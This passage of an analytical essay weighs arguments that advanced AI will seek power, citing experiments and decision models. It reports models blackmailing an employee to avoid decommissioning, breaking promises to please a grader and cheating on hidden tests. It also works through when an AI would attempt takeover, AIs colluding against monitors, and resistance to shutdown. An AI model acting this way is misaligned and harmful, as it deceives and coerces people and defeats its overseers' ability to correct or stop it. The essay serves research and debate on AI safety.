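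Amodei does worry about what he calls a more moderate and robust version of the argument. Models develop many strange behaviors, some of which will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate everyone else, or simply have a power-hungry personality. Amodei also expects failures to be correlated, because companies use similar training methods, so there might be no well-behaved AIs to protect us from the others. He therefore considers misalignment a serious risk, but not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

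A detailed review of the essay, *on the adolescence of technology*, accuses Amodei of attacking a strawman. The reviewer argues that power is as useful for a complicated set of goals as for a single one, and that an AI's psychological complexity will disappear as it becomes capable enough to act optimally. One commenter rejects the strawman charge but still disagrees with Amodei, arguing that what he calls a hidden assumption is a conclusion that pessimists have argued for. The commenter quotes Yudkowsky, who writes that a superintelligence that wants a hundred things gives "exactly the same results" as one that wants paperclips. If most of these things have diminishing returns for the AI, it will spend nearly all its resources on the one whose returns diminish most slowly.

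Yudkowsky is right about where the resources go, but it does not follow that the other goals make no difference. Suppose an AI divides a billion units of resources between people and paperclips, giving people h units and paperclips p. Let its total satisfaction be

(1 − e⁻ʰ) + ln(1 + p).

The first part quickly approaches its limit of 1, while the second part never stops growing. The AI does best when one more unit would add equally to both parts, which means e⁻ʰ = 1/(1 + p), or h = ln(1 + p). Since p is almost a billion, h is about 20.7. Paperclips get nearly everything, as Yudkowsky predicts. But people get nearly as much as this AI could want them to have, because the part of its satisfaction that concerns them is only about a billionth below its limit.

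The AI's minor goal saves many lives if a unit is enough to sustain a city, but none if a unit is a teaspoon of water. The number of an AI's goals therefore matters much less than whether one of them is a real concern for people, in a form that people would recognize. Amodei's humanlike personas make such a concern more likely but don't guarantee it, and an AI like the one in the example might still take control of everything first.

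The reply about multiple goals also doesn't address the second half of Amodei's objection, that training can shape a model's methods as well as its aims. The reviewer answers that an agent can pursue power without judging everything by results. On this view, a virtuous agent and a rule-following agent would also conclude that becoming more powerful is good, though the rule-following agent might do so within its rules. This supports the pursuit claim, but an agent that gains power only in ways its rules allow might never disempower anyone.

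Another participant in the same discussion predicts more specifically that if companies build a superhuman researcher mainly by rewarding it for research, they should expect an AI whose main drive is to do research *now*, with any longer-term aims secondary. Such an AI could be dangerous if people got in the way of its experiments. But it is less clear whether it would care what happens a century from now, and the argument for near-certain takeover depends on goals that long-term.

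### Blackmail, advice and stories

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that give some idea of what training does to language models. It studies a failure that Anthropic had found in its own models and its competitors'. The researchers used fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its assigned goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, the model read emails showing that an employee was about to decommission it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

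One of these cases bears directly on Thorstad's point about moral understanding. In its reasoning, the model identified that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail and called this "an ethical gray area". It still went ahead, on the grounds that the stakes were high and decommissioning would end its ability to pursue its goal.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the behavior away, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

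The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI faced no temptation itself but gave careful advice to a user with an ethical problem. The quality of the advice made a large difference. The rate was 19% when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of misbehavior than the models trained on the dilemmas themselves.

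In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories resembled the test. Such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make models harmless.

Learning to give advice changed what the model did when it was itself under pressure, which counts against the idea that developers can shape only the behavior they train on directly. The results also fit Amodei's account of personas. Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved mainly because their safety training had covered chat but not independent action, so they treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and played the part of a science-fiction AI. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

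But the experiments are about misalignment in general rather than the catastrophic kind. The models got their goals from the prompt, and the tests measured what they would do to achieve them. Nobody tested whether training had given a model far-reaching goals of its own. The experiments are most relevant to how much weight a model gives to people, which training evidently can increase, at least in systems too weak to take over.

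Even there, the change may be shallower than it appears from the numbers. The models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what *they* believe, and this gap remained in the more advanced Claude Opus 4.5. They had not merely memorized the constitution, though, since models that could recall more of it also blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, and they call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

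### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning relies on a *grader*, usually an automatic process that scores a model's work. A model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader will reward. The two are hard to tell apart because good graders reward what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

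The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. From the documents, one copy learned that graders prefer one way of writing a loop in computer code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

gap = (how often the first copy uses style A) − (how often the second copy uses style A),

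where A is the style that the first copy thinks graders like. A model that ignores everyone's preferences has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the grader has a large positive gap. If it follows users instead, the gap is negative. To check the method, the researchers built models that they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which party it was.

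Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership more than earlier versions did. When the researchers set users against the leadership, with no grader involved, the gap between the two changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more obedient to everyone.

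A more worrying test involved honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could complete its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. The late version sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning and still did what it believed the grader would reward.

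This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a goal its developers did not intend. A model that breaks a promise because it thinks the grader would approve has adopted something fairly close to its training target as a goal, which counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's and lc's doubts that training has this effect.

It is much weaker evidence of a goal that would lead to takeover. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward on the current episode (its present attempt at a task). Such a goal does not extend far into the future. Redwood Research also considers it quite plausible that motives like this will take few resources to satisfy, in which case they are not open-ended in practice either. Such an AI might still seize control of its grader if it could do so before the episode ended, and an episode might one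 day last months.

A model could also please its grader for the sake of something else, such as avoiding retraining until it can pursue a distant goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark and colleagues explain that their definition covers both motives without distinguishing them. Their results are therefore compatible with an AI that only wants a good score and with one that wants the score to protect a distant goal, but only the second kind of AI fits the argument for near-certain takeover.

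Cheating on tests is similarly ambiguous evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The result is relevant to misalignment in general, because a model that cheats has a goal or habit its developers did not want. But a model could cheat just to pass the test, without having a broader goal of gaining power.

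### Which traits spread

If training can spread traits that nobody rewarded, developers need to know which ones. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrowed a tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, which assumes that offspring inherit a trait unchanged, it is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z measures the trait, w is an individual's reproductive success, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to reproduce more successfully. In reinforcement learning, the individuals are a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more common.

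Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the share rises after one round to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 11.8%.

After 20 rounds it is about 81%. Nobody rewarded the model for thinking about its grader, and that trait may not have caused the extra success. It could have spread because it regularly accompanied something that did, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. Their estimates closely matched the changes they observed in language models.

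Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar aim. It introduces a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more common during training, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. Such measurements could eventually replace some of the argument about what training is likely to produce. For now, both works describe a general process that can spread harmless and helpful traits as well as dangerous ones.

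*Physics of RL* suggests, using a simplified mathematical model, that more varied training favors reward-seeking. A trick that works on one kind of programming problem earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every kind of task. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it is very rare at the start, if the training is varied enough.

The pessimists' argument that Amodei describes has the same structure, with power in place of reward. But most training tasks probably offer much less opportunity to gain power than to please a grader. A model fixing a bug or proving a theorem can always think about how someone will score its work, but it can usually gain little power. That may change as companies train models to run businesses or manage other AIs.

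Training can't directly reward a disposition to take over the world if no training task offers the chance to do so. The disposition could still develop alongside a trait that training does reward, such as persistence in long projects. If it affected behavior only when takeover was possible, it would never lower a score in training, so training would not penalize it.

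## When an AI with a reason to take power would take it

If training gives an AI far-reaching goals that more power would serve, the AI has a reason to take power, but it might have better reasons not to. Thorstad criticizes Carlsmith's 2021 report for covering this point too quickly, and Carlsmith has since partly agreed. In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith writes that people too often leave instrumental convergence "amorphous", and that he did so in earlier work. He now thinks we have to consider all of an AI's options and everything it cares about, not just whether one part of its motives gives it some incentive to seek power.

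Carlsmith says an AI "goes rogue" when it tries to gain or keep power in harmful ways its developers did not intend. He sets out three groups of conditions for this.

The *agency* conditions require that the AI be able to compare plans and choose one, act on that choice, and stick to the plan long enough to carry it out. A language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its own words by predicting their consequences. The AI must also consider going rogue. An honest employee may never have thought of embezzling, and would reject the idea immediately if she did. A sociopath may never have thought of robbing an elderly neighbor, but would like the idea. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on an AI that resembles the sociopath, because people would be safe only as long as a superintelligence kept overlooking something it would gladly do.

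The *motivation* conditions are that the AI cares at least a little about what happens in the world, and that it looks far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other people's computers, even if they would be useful.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet, or nearly meet, these two groups of conditions by default, because companies want AIs that can design experiments and run businesses. He is less sure how far ahead such AIs will plan. He sees no strong commercial reason to build one that plans over unlimited time, though helping a company grow for five years requires some planning ahead. Training could also produce long-term goals by accident, for instance if an AI learned to prevent harm and applied this to the whole future.

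The *incentive* conditions, which correspond to the overall-incentive claim, are that going rogue is the AI's best choice overall, by its own standards. Carlsmith finds it much less clear that AIs will meet these conditions, even if they are superintelligent.

### Weighing a takeover

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on four quantities:

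- *Satisfaction* (S) is how much she likes her best honest option, which is to keep doing her job.
- *Ambition* (A) is how much she wants the $10 million, given that she would have to spend it abroad under a false name.
- *Inhibition* (I) is how much she minds what she would have to do to get the money, such as lying and stealing.
- *Failure aversion* is how much she wants to avoid failing. Failing to get into the system might not bother her much, but going to prison would. F stands for the value she gives to failure, so a low F means a strong aversion.

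Carlsmith doesn't put this into a formula or assume that an AI strictly maximizes expected value. But for an agent that does, with a probability p of success, trying is worth

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F,

and the agent will try only if this is greater than S.

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to seize control of the world. For illustration, say success is worth A = 1 to the AI, its slight aversion to the necessary steps is I = 0.05, and failure is worth F = 0.

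| Chance of success (p) | Value of trying | Value of behaving (S) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.9 | Behave |
| 99% | 0.9405 | 0.9 | Take over |
| 99% | 0.9405 | 0.95 | Behave |

Control of the world would be equally useful to the AI in all three cases. In the first, it doesn't try to take power because the attempt is too risky. In the last, it doesn't try because it is already getting nearly everything it wants. When S is 0.9, an attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above about 94.7%. If failure were as bad for it as success is good (F = −1), the chance would have to be above about 97.4%.

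An AI with less to lose would accept worse odds. If it expected its developers to retrain it next week toward a different goal, behaving might be worth only 0.4 to it, and a 50% chance of taking over would be enough for it to try.

The formula also assumes the AI decides only once. An AI with an even chance of success today could behave until its chances were better. In item 14 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects an AI to wait until it has little to learn from another month's delay. But waiting is also risky for the AI, because the developers might discover its intentions or build a competitor.

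An AI might also misjudge its chances. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's account, assumes that the AI has a realistic chance of success and estimates that chance fairly well. An overconfident AI might try to take power too early and fail, and the failed attempt would warn everyone else.

### When a slight preference is enough

Much of the classic literature on AI risk imagines a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith takes a slightly stronger version, an AI that could take over the world extremely easily and in many different ways, and shows how much this simplifies the decision. The AI is almost certain to succeed, so it can ignore the consequences of failure. It also has so many routes to choose from that it can probably find one it doesn't mind taking, so I is close to zero. It will therefore take over if

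A > S,

which means that it only has to prefer having taken over, however slightly, to the best it could get by behaving. Carlsmith concludes that only "very weak forms" of instrumental convergence are necessary in this case. Tarsney's finding that convergence is most predictive near absolute power points the same way.

If takeover is difficult or there are few ways to do it, the inference becomes much harder. To predict that an AI will take over, one then has to know how much it minds lying, how bad failure would be for it and how well it is doing already. Carlsmith thinks ordinary training might leave an AI quite uninterested in a 1% chance of ruling the world that required a lot of lying, stealing and murder, even if ruling the world would help with one of its long-term goals.

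The less an AI would gain by taking over, the more likely success has to be for the attempt to be worthwhile. An AI that gets 99.99% of what it wants by behaving needs a chance of success above 99.99%, even if it has no inhibitions and F is 0. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* accepts that agents that maximize a utility function often have reason to control everything, but makes an exception for those that are easily satisfied or care only about the near future. An easily satisfied AI might still take over to make sure of what it has, as with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, but it would gain so little that a tiny risk or a mild scruple could stop it. Anyone who predicts that AIs with almost any goal would take over therefore has to claim that the attempt would carry almost no risk for them.

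The arguments for near-certain catastrophe also rely on the claim that an AI could get around almost any inhibition developers gave it. For example, an AI trained never to lie might find a way of deceiving people that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Carlsmith replies that developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions could also rule out manipulation, hacking, anything else people would object to at the time, and finally takeover itself. Inhibitions that broad would cover the workarounds as well. Whether developers can instill them, and whether they would survive as the AI becomes more capable, is a question about training.

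### Where the high-confidence arguments assume an easy takeover

Yudkowsky writes in item 2 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that a sufficiently powerful AI "will not find it difficult" to reach overpowering capabilities without relying on human infrastructure. In his nanotechnology scenario, the AI has practically no risk of losing a war.

Premise 3 of Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* includes the assumption that some early developers will be able to build systems that could gain a decisive strategic advantage if they wanted one. He needs this assumption because he argues only that an AI would kill everyone if it had an easy and reliable enough way to do so.

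Chapter 6 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is called "We'd Lose". According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, it covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

These authors state the assumption openly and argue for it, so Thorstad's charge applies less to them than to Carlsmith's report. If they are right about how easy takeover would be, they don't need to show that an AI would want power very much. But then they can't be more confident in their conclusion than they are that the AI will be in such a strong position, unless they have another argument for the cases where it isn't.

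### Would the first superintelligence be able to take over alone?

Soares defends the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in comments on Carlsmith's report, which Bensinger quotes in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. Like Yudkowsky, Soares expects an AI to build tiny machines out of proteins and hire people online, and thinks the main obstacle is high-quality thinking.

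Soares also expects abilities to arrive in jumps. Working out 90% of how to build a nanomachine doesn't give you a machine that is 90% as useful. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

The comparison with six-year-olds is a good reason to doubt that large numbers can always make up for a lack of ability. But the AIs that might defend us against the first superintelligence would probably include its immediate predecessors, which could be nearly as capable. Soares would have to show that the gap between one generation of AIs and the next would be more like the gap between engineers and children than the gap between two groups of engineers.

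The gap could be large if AI passes through the human range as quickly as MIRI expects, since people would have little time to prepare their defenses with the help of AIs of roughly human ability. However, MIRI also expects weaker AIs to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than humans at others. If they become superhuman at finding security flaws early, defenders could repair a lot of software before an AI that is superhuman at everything appears, though attackers could use the same skill.

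Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if progress were very fast. His best guess is that even a barely superintelligent system could easily escape the best containment people could manage today. But he points out that somewhat weaker AIs will already have changed the world by the time the first superintelligence arrives. The company that builds it may have used large numbers of these AIs to improve its security and test its monitoring, and other companies will have powerful AIs of their own. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over many fast copies of an AI that is only somewhat better than humans.

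A small lead could become decisive if AIs improve faster as they become more capable. Suppose one company's AI has a capability of 1/(12 − t) after t months, and a competitor one month behind has 1/(13 − t). The leader starts about 8% ahead. After 11 months, it is twice as capable as its competitor, and three days before the end of the twelfth month, about 11 times as capable. With exponential growth, the ratio between them would stay constant.

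Carlsmith discusses a model of this kind but doubts that it holds given real-world complications. The formula implies that the leader's capability becomes infinite after 12 months, which is impossible. Growth might slow long before then if the company ran short of chips or had to wait for experiments. To keep improving, a superintelligence might also have to train new AIs that differ from it in important ways. It could then take over only with their cooperation, unless it could control them better than its developers had controlled it.

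Neither side has shown whether the first superintelligence could take over alone. That uncertainty is enough to make the danger serious, but a prediction of near-certain catastrophe that relies on one AI winning easily needs more support.

### Takeover by many systems

In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger has a fallback argument in case no early AI system can kill everyone by itself. Several might be able to do it together. He expects early systems to be able to coordinate, and to do so if none of them values human control for its own sake.

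Carlsmith agrees that takeover by many systems would be harder to prevent. He is optimistic about avoiding a single dominant AI largely because other powerful AIs could help restrain it, but then people would depend on those AIs. He calls this sort of situation a *global vulnerability condition*, in which humanity stays in control only if its efforts to restrict AIs keep working, if the AIs choose not to take power, or through some combination of the two. He thinks we are heading for such a condition by default.

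The AIs could take over by working together, as when an AI that is supposed to monitor another recognizes a dangerous action and approves it anyway. They could also act separately. If one company's AI went rogue and people asked another company's AI for help, the second might take the opportunity to go rogue too. Carlsmith thinks that if such an attempt were very likely to succeed and could be made in many ways, the argument from a slight preference would also apply to groups of AIs.

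The members of such a group might not have to be superintelligent. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that AIs with human-level skills could win if there were enough of them. It compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that the research and other desk work that Karnofsky and others imagine these AIs doing would not be enough, because turning the results into economic value also requires developing products. This is a good reason to doubt that they would quickly build an economy to match ours, but a weaker reason to think that they couldn't do enormous damage, particularly if they could pay people to help.

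A large number of AIs might also include very few independent decision-makers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, told interviewer Rodriguez that if there are between one and five leading companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs, "basically 10 minds" will decide almost everything. Copies of one AI are likely to share its long-term goals, which would make cooperation easier. But Carlsmith points out that they might not cooperate, because each copy might want power only for itself, as clones of a selfish psychopath would.

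The strength of the convergence claim needed depends heavily on how many AIs must take part in a takeover. Suppose each of ten AIs has a 30% chance of being willing to take over, and their motives are independent. If any one of them could do it alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about 97%. If takeover requires all ten, the chance that all are willing is about 1 in 170,000. But if similar training makes them either all willing or all unwilling, the chance is 30% whether takeover requires one AI or all ten. A real takeover would probably need more than one but fewer than all ten. So anyone who drops the assumption that a single AI could win has to defend a convergence claim that covers more of the AIs, or explain why their motives would be so similar.

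People who argue that catastrophe is nearly certain also have to explain why the AIs would cooperate with one another against us. Carlsmith asks why a large group of people doesn't get together to steal everything owned by a man called Bob. The law and people's consciences are part of the reason, but the theft would also be hard to organize, each thief would get only a small share, and they have no particular reason to choose Bob. AIs with different goals would likewise have to divide the world, and some might get a better deal from an alliance that included humans.

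*The polarity problem draft* argues that humanity could survive among several superintelligences if enough of them were aligned. Even if most were not, people might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do in international politics. Humans couldn't join the deals that Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make by reading one another's code, but countries form alliances without being able to read one another's minds. A better reason for pessimism is that people might not have much to offer a superintelligence, whereas small countries usually have something to offer their allies.

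An AI's options also depend on the world it lives in. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a single dominant AI, which could redistribute everything as it liked, with a world in which many AIs trade peacefully under human laws and property rights. An AI in the second world could get much of what it wanted by trading and would lose a lot if the others punished it for breaking the rules, so it would attempt a takeover only if its odds of success were very good.

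Such a peace could be fragile. Carlsmith imagines one AI starting a rebellion and others joining, without having planned it together, because they expect it to win and want a share. A war or natural disaster could also make takeover easier for many AIs at once. But he thinks some safeguards wouldn't depend on the good will of powerful agents. Looking for hidden weaknesses in code, for example, doesn't seem to require an AI with long-term goals, or perhaps an agent at all.

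### Would Thorstad rob an easier bank?

Thorstad's bank-robbery example applies even if takeover would be easy. The expectation of getting caught deters most people from robbery, and it would not deter a superintelligence. But Thorstad would refuse to rob the bank even if he could get away with it. In Carlsmith's terms, he prefers to behave even when his chance of success is 100%.

A better but still incomplete answer is that an AI might have several ways to take power. There are many ways to get money, and Thorstad earns a salary, which his conscience allows. An AI that strongly objects to violence might also find a peaceful way to take over, perhaps by making itself so useful that people could no longer manage without it. This could leave everyone alive, so an objection to killing wouldn't be enough to stop it.

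But Thorstad also cares about the welfare of the people he would be robbing, which is partly an objection to the result. However gently an AI took over, people would no longer control their own future. An AI that minded this couldn't avoid the problem by taking over in a different way, so its objection would make success itself less attractive and reduce A. Carlsmith allows for this when he notes that the prize might put an AI off. If A fell from 1 to 0.8 while S stayed at 0.9, the AI would behave even if it were certain to succeed and had no inhibitions about the means.

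An AI's objection to harming people would stop it only if the objection outweighed what it would gain by taking over. If behaving were worth only 0.5 to the same AI, it would take over even though it minded what this did to people. So Thorstad asks for slightly too much when he writes that someone predicting catastrophe must show that AIs would be "so utterly unconcerned with the consequences" that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity. An AI could be quite concerned and still take over if it had enough to gain. Thorstad presumably has a reasonably good life without the bank's money, whereas an AI that wanted to use whole galaxies might get almost none of what it wanted by behaving.

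If takeover is easy, then, a weaker preference for power is enough to make an AI attempt it, but AIs with that preference may be rare. To predict takeover with near-certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that training will almost never produce an AI that cares more about people's control over their own future than about what it could gain by taking over.

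## Whether AI systems would resist shutdown and correction

An AI with a dangerous goal is much less of a threat if people can switch it off and fix it. If an AI accepts correction, its developers can make a serious mistake and still try again, which would weaken Yudkowsky's warning that humanity has to get alignment right the first time. Anyone nearly certain of catastrophe therefore has to claim that developers will almost always fail to build an AI that accepts correction, or that they won't notice anything wrong until it is too late.

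Researchers call an AI that accepts correction *corrigible*. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues defined the term in their 2015 paper "Corrigibility". On their definition, as set out in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible AI tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It also doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

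In item 23 of his list, Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". He borrows Russell's point that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead, and argues that an AI that chooses actions by their results will notice that the same is true of almost any task. He adds that many arguments against accepting correction may occur to an AI only once it is highly intelligent.

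In item 24 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky describes two ways to make a powerful AI safe. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and so needs no correction. He considers this far too complicated for a first try. The second is to build an AI that doesn't share our values exactly but lets people correct it. He thinks this is slightly more workable but would still fail, because developers would be training the AI to go against its own general reasoning. He compares it to training a machine on arithmetic until it grasps addition, then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The machine might learn to give that answer in training, but the lesson would probably fail on very different problems.

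Yudkowsky's comparison with arithmetic assumes part of what he needs to show. The sum is 444 whatever the machine's goals are, but whether an AI should resist shutdown depends on its goals. If it wanted its operators to stay in charge, letting them switch it off would not be a mistake.

### Why the coffee argument isn't enough

Someone who says that a dead agent can't fetch coffee might be defending any of three claims. The *usefulness claim* is that staying on helps an AI achieve most goals. The *resistance claim* is that most capable AIs would resist shutdown. The *engineering claim* is that developers have no feasible way to build a useful AI that doesn't resist shutdown.

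The usefulness claim is close to true by definition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, it follows logically that an agent shut down early achieves less of it, whether or not one accepts instrumental convergence. The paper's argument still needs a separate assumption that the agent treats this as a loss.

Thorstad objects to the prediction that AI systems would resist shutdown and correction much as he objects to predictions of power-seeking, since staying on could help with some of an AI's goals while harming others. He also complained that Turner and colleagues' theorem was about avoiding shutdown rather than disempowering humanity, but that complaint has less force here because the dispute is about avoiding shutdown.

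Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about unfamiliar situations supports the resistance claim more directly. Thorstad objects to its assumption that training is no guide to how a system will behave in such situations. He points out that a person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, and he thinks modern AI systems generalize in much the same way. This is a good objection to giving every untested goal equal weight, but an AI can also generalize the wrong lesson, as the agent in CoinRun did.

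High-confidence arguments need the engineering claim, because developers will try to build AIs that allow shutdown. The usefulness claim doesn't imply the engineering claim. Similarly, gravity pulls on every aircraft, but people learned to build ones that fly. A pessimist could fairly add that nobody knew how in 1800, and that anyone who jumped off a cliff in a flying machine then would have died. Whether AI developers are in a similar position depends on which designs are available to them. In the premise about careful developers, Bensinger explicitly states that they are in that position.

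Thorstad examines a similar claim, which he calls Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty. The claim is that it is difficult to design an otherwise competent AI that, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, shuts down on request and doesn't try to prevent the request. He argues that the usual reasoning doesn't establish even this, since a catastrophe would badly set back many of the goals an AI might have. Ruling those goals out requires assuming that the AI gives human welfare no weight, or that other things easily outweigh it.

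Yudkowsky and Soares do assume this about superintelligences, so they could accept Thorstad's point. But they would also need more than Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty, because engineers often succeed at difficult tasks, such as landing a spacecraft on Mars.

### What the impossibility results rule out

The best support for the engineering claim comes from two theorems, one in the 2015 paper on corrigibility and one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley (2025) explains the idea behind both in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 10 both to shutting down today and to running for another year. It has no reason to interfere with its off switch. If its work for the coming year becomes slightly more promising, so that running is worth 10.1, it prefers to keep running and may resist shutdown. If running is worth 9.9, it may try to get itself shut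 down. To prevent both, developers would have to keep the two values exactly equal, which they could rarely do.

Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it. He makes some standard assumptions about consistent preferences, and assumes that the agent cares only about the results of its choice, not about whether it has interfered with the button. It follows that the agent will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running to what it expects if it is shut down.

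Thorstad answers with a story about his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog wants to eat it, but he would rather drop it than disobey. His owner therefore can't use what the dog wants without a command to predict what he will do after one. Thorstad thinks a request to shut down could change an AI's choice in two ways.

First, the request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an AI values completing its plan at 1, a catastrophe at −100 and shutdown at 0. If it puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth

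0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899,

so it prefers to continue. If a frantic request from its operators raises that chance to 5%, carrying on is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, and it prefers to stop. Second, an AI that respects people's wishes may object to defying a request, even if the results would otherwise be the same.

Neither effect would stop an AI that cared only about paperclips, because a catastrophe for people would not be a catastrophe for it. An AI might also dismiss its operators' request as a mistake if it thought it understood people's interests better than the operators did. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on how the AI is trained, as do most replies to the pessimists. The argument from the theorems also depends on training, because they show that a certain kind of agent will rarely be indifferent to shutdown, but not that developers can build only agents of that kind.

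Thornley doubts that developers can rely on training an AI to respect shutdown requests, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. For example, manipulating the user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance, but avoiding it by doing good work does not. Training could therefore fail in the usual ways, and nobody could reliably check whether it had. *The shutdown problem*, an earlier statement of Thornley's proposal, notes a difficulty with a physical off switch, which would have to keep working and stay under human control.

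### An AI that doesn't mind when it stops

Thornley's solution is to drop an assumption both theorems share, that the agent's preferences are complete. With incomplete preferences, you might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. If someone adds chocolate chips to the mint, you might prefer it to plain mint but still have no preference between it and pistachio. This could not happen if you gave each flavor a score and always wanted the one with the highest score.

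Thornley proposes training AIs to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length. An AI that likes paperclips would prefer making ten in an hour to making five in an hour, but would have no preference between an hour with five paperclips and a year with a billion. Thornley uses "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one option reliably, and an AI that lacks a preference picks at random.

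Under some further conditions, such an AI will never pay to change how long it is likely to run. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about tasks such as drafting a mayor's speech. The model has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, in which case its draft will score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, in which case it will score 9. It can spend effort on reducing the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Its expected score rises from

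0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0

to

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5,

so a model that simply maximized its score would pay. A model of Thornley's kind would refuse, because its draft gets worse by one point whenever the shutdown comes.

Cullen and colleagues trained two small language models by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of run. The average probability of paying to influence shutdown fell from 62% to 30% in a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% in a Llama model. In both models, the share of questions on which paying was the more likely choice fell from more than half to less than 1%. The training questions had involved no probabilities, so the training's effect extended to a somewhat different kind of problem. But the models were small, the questions were multiple-choice, and both models still gave a fair amount of probability to the wrong answer.

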